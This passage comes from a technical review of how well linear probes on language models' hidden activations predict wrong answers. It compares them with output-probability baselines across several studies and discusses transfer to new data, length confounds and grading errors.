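The Anthropic team also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they knew it. The predictions partly generalised to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to express their confidence in words. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) trains models to answer "I don't know" to questions beyond their knowledge, and *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) argues, as its title says, that training is necessary. A newer method, ESMA, aims to make a model's claims about its knowledge match its answers. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the original model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when the question began with "Do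 you know the answer?". After ESMA training, it answered both versions correctly.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it is hard to tell how much it improved the confidence estimates and how much it improved the answers. Image classifiers trained to abstain have the same problem, but probes avoid it because they don't change the model.

### How a probe works

Srey and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of questions in five steps:

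1. **Collect answers.** The model answers about 1,000 questions from each set, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. **Grade them.** A second language model judges the free-form answers, and a program checks the multiple-choice and yes/no answers.
3. **Record activations.** One version keeps the last layer's activations at the final token. Another averages activations over all tokens and layers.
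4. **Fit the probe.** A logistic regression learns from 80% of the graded answers.
5. **Test it.** The probe scores the remaining 20%, and the researchers compute its AUROC.

The probe's output is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w^\top f + b)$$

where *f* contains the activations, rescaled to a common range, *w* and *b* are the fitted weights, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1.

A trained probe on a language model is much like a confidence head on an image classifier, but it has many more errors to learn from. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, got 36% of its TriviaQA questions wrong in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 graded answers gave most of the benefit. As with images, hidden activations can help only where the probabilities leave out information or rank answers in the wrong order.

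### Comparisons with a probability baseline

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient* compares several scores on Llama 3.2 3B's answers. The table gives each score's AUROC. The correctness probe is the paper's "PC probe", which appears to predict whether an answer is right.

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 66.4% | 65.6% | 69.0% |
| Correctness probe | 81.3% | 66.9% | 64.2% |
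| Probe for semantic entropy | 72.3% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 88.4% | 73.7% | 68.8% |

The correctness probe was 15 points better than log-probability on TriviaQA, about the same on BioASQ and five points worse on MedicalQA. The standard deviations are 3 to 6 points, so only the TriviaQA difference is clear. Semantic entropy outperformed the probe on TriviaQA, but it requires extra samples.

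Results were similarly mixed for two code-writing models in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026). On DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 84.2% and token entropy's was 83.8%, but the test included only 19 problems with both right and wrong attempts. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe's AUROC was 67.7%, below log-probability's 70.3%. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a probe fitted on just 50 examples reached 69.3% on general questions, well above log-probability.

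Some of the probes' wins depend on a badly used baseline. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 30% for perplexity on TriviaQA. Chance is 50%, so perplexity is ranking the answers backwards, and reversing the ranking would give 70%.

The largest gap comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who tested 22 detectors. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B on three of their six collections. The middle row is for a classifier they fitted on summary statistics of the token log-probabilities, such as the mean, minimum and variance.

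| Score | HaluBench | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Classifier fitted on log-probabilities | 76% | 62% | 52% |
| Probe on hidden activations | 91% | 75% | 46% |

These results probably don't measure how well a probe finds a model's own errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the HaluBench and RAGTruth answers as freely generated, but they list one fixed set of labels for each collection, with exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers in HaluBench. Twelve models are very unlikely to all produce that split. The labels therefore seem to belong to answers supplied with the collection, in which case the log-probability is the one Llama assigns to text it didn't generate. A control that compared only the wording of answers also reached 77% on HaluBench in their results table, although they say elsewhere that it was at chance.

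### Moving the probe to new questions

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well they work outside their training data. They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for perfect ordering and 0 for random ordering. Each value in the table is an average over three test sets. The short answers come from SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, and the long ones from news summaries and medical questions. The probe reads activations from the model's middle layer.

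| Model and answers | Whole-answer probability | Probe, same data set | Probe, mix of other data sets | Probe, one other set, same task | Probe, several sets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B, short | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, long | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

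For short answers on Llama, the probe had a small lead over the whole-answer probability when its training and test questions came from the same data set, but lost that lead when they came from different ones. On Gemma, the probe trailed the whole-answer probability even on its own data set, although an attention-based probe reached 0.66 there. For long answers, the whole-answer probability was useless. The probe found some errors on its own data set but was close to chance on most others.

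Stacey and colleagues found that a new probe trained on each data set still works, so the activations still contain the information on new data, but their relation to correctness changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes the same problem, with better transfer between some tasks than others. Stacey's team also found that the choice of layer matters much more when a probe is used on a task it wasn't trained on. Averaged over both models, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on their own data sets and 0.25 when they had trained on a different task, while last-layer probes scored 0.52 and −0.05.

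Other groups report similar failures. In a transfer test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe trained on HaluBench had an AUROC of 80% on HaluBench and 48% to 60% on the other five collections. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) finds near-random performance outside the training data for both simple probes and more elaborate detectors. According to Stacey and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that probes rarely beat untrained baselines on new data.

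Some probes do transfer to new kinds of data. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual question, and they beat the models' stated confidence. They use activations from before the model writes anything, so there is no answer probability to compare them with. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports good transfer for probes on models that grade other models' work, though results were weaker on one benchmark, RewardBench.

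Srey and colleagues tested a harder kind of transfer, from short benchmark answers to individual claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. Their probes were among the best methods on Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma and Llama, scores that needed no training often did as well as the probes or better.

### Extra information or labelled errors?

Unlike a plain output probability, a probe uses the model's hidden activations and is trained on graded answers. Training a classifier on the output probabilities with the same grades helps separate the effects of these two advantages.

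On HaluBench, that step raised AUROC from 56% to 76%, closing more than half of the gap between the average log-probability and the probe. Some of this gain comes from using more than the average log-probability, but none of it requires hidden activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different target, whether a model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to misleading shortcuts. A fitted entropy score had an AUROC of 72.7%. The probe's AUROC was 3.3 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 7.4 points lower to 14.1 points higher. The paper recommends comparing probes with a fitted score by default.

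Labels also help with calibration. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes gave well-calibrated probabilities without adjustment, but scores computed from the output generally had lower calibration error after both were adjusted on labelled data.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, reliable hallucination detection becomes possible when the detector trains on statements labelled as incorrect as well as on correct ones.

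Labels don't fully explain the probes' advantage, though. Srey and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear classifier on 19 sets of features, including several based on probabilities. Activations and attention patterns were among the best when the training and test questions came from the same data set, so they seem to contain information that those summaries of the probabilities leave out. Their lead narrowed considerably on new data sets.

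Stacey and colleagues averaged the ranks from the probe and the whole-answer probability, giving the probe less weight the further an answer's activations lay from the training data. On Gemma's short answers, the combination scored 0.67 on familiar data, compared with 0.58 for the probe and 0.64 for the probability. This improvement also suggests that the probe is more than a noisier version of the probability. On unfamiliar data, the method relied mostly on the probability and scored 0.61 to 0.64. It did not work well for long answers, where the probability is a poor fallback.

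*Inside-Out* (2025) looks for factual knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. A probe identified correct answers better than any score based on the model's output in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of fact. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output-based score was always P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. P(True) accounts for Llama's small gap, so asking the model can recover some of what the answer probabilities miss. The probe was trained on labelled answers, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

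Probes can also help predict errors before the model states an answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 75.8%, compared with 64.1% for a classifier that used only the text and 51.5%, close to guessing, for the token probabilities. The test included only 45 wrong answers. Much of the signal seems to reflect question difficulty, because the activations added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

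### Length and difficulty

Hard questions often produce long answers, and a probe may score well by detecting either difficulty or length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that difficulty, length and the form of the answer all predict correctness. Such clues can be useful in practice, but length can be measured without access to a model's activations.

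*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests this on 444 programming tasks. The length of the task description predicted whether the model's first program would pass with an AUROC of 65.7%. The researchers then removed the part of each activation that was linearly predictable from length. A probe on what remained reached 88.1%, so length alone can't account for its success, though this control doesn't remove other signs of difficulty.

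### When the grading is wrong

Many researchers grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count a score below 0.3 as an error. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.29. This grading therefore counts a correct answer as an error because it is a full sentence, and any detector that gives longer answers higher error scores gets credit for flagging it.

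*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that AUROC can depend heavily on how answers are graded. On Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 85.2% with ROUGE grades but only 58.4% with grades from a language model. In another test, repeating content in Mistral's answers without changing the facts raised the measured AUROC from 85.2% to 96.4%.

Length was also a strong detector with the better grades. On Llama-3.1-8B, with example answers in the prompt, the spread in length over ten sampled answers had an average AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 77.3% for semantic entropy and 78.4% for perplexity. These detectors were untrained. A trained probe could be more vulnerable, because it learns from the grades and can pick up the grader's mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by the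 detector and the grader distorts AUROC systematically, so a larger test set won't remove the distortion.

Language models are better graders than ROUGE, but still unreliable. When three people checked 200 answers, 74% of those the language model had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE had marked wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both may do better on ordinary answers.

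Whether a probe appears to work can depend on how the answers are graded. Stacey and colleagues trained a probe on long medical answers graded by a language model. It scored 0.69 when a language model also graded the test answers, but −0.08 when AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, graded them. AlignScore gave low marks to answers that said only "yes" or "no", so a probe trained on its grades could do fairly well by detecting whether the model had elaborated. Grading also affected how well probes transferred between tasks. After training on other tasks, Llama's probe kept 71% of its original score when a language model graded the short test answers, and 56% when AlignScore did.

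### Which models the evidence covers

None of these comparisons shows whether probes beat output probabilities on the strongest proprietary models. Probes need access to hidden activations, which the companies that run those models don't normally give outsiders. The largest model that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested has 72 billion parameters, and Stacey's team used none above 9 billion in its main comparison. Srey and colleagues suggest running a closed model's text through an open model and probing the open model instead. Such a probe can assess the text, but it has no access to the closed model's own activations.

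There is also little evidence for models that reason at length before answering. Srey and colleagues switched off the models' built-in thinking mode in their tests. When they asked for a one-sentence explanation before the answer, the probes usually became worse at finding errors, even though the models' accuracy did not fall. With longer reasoning, the probes regained some of the lost performance.
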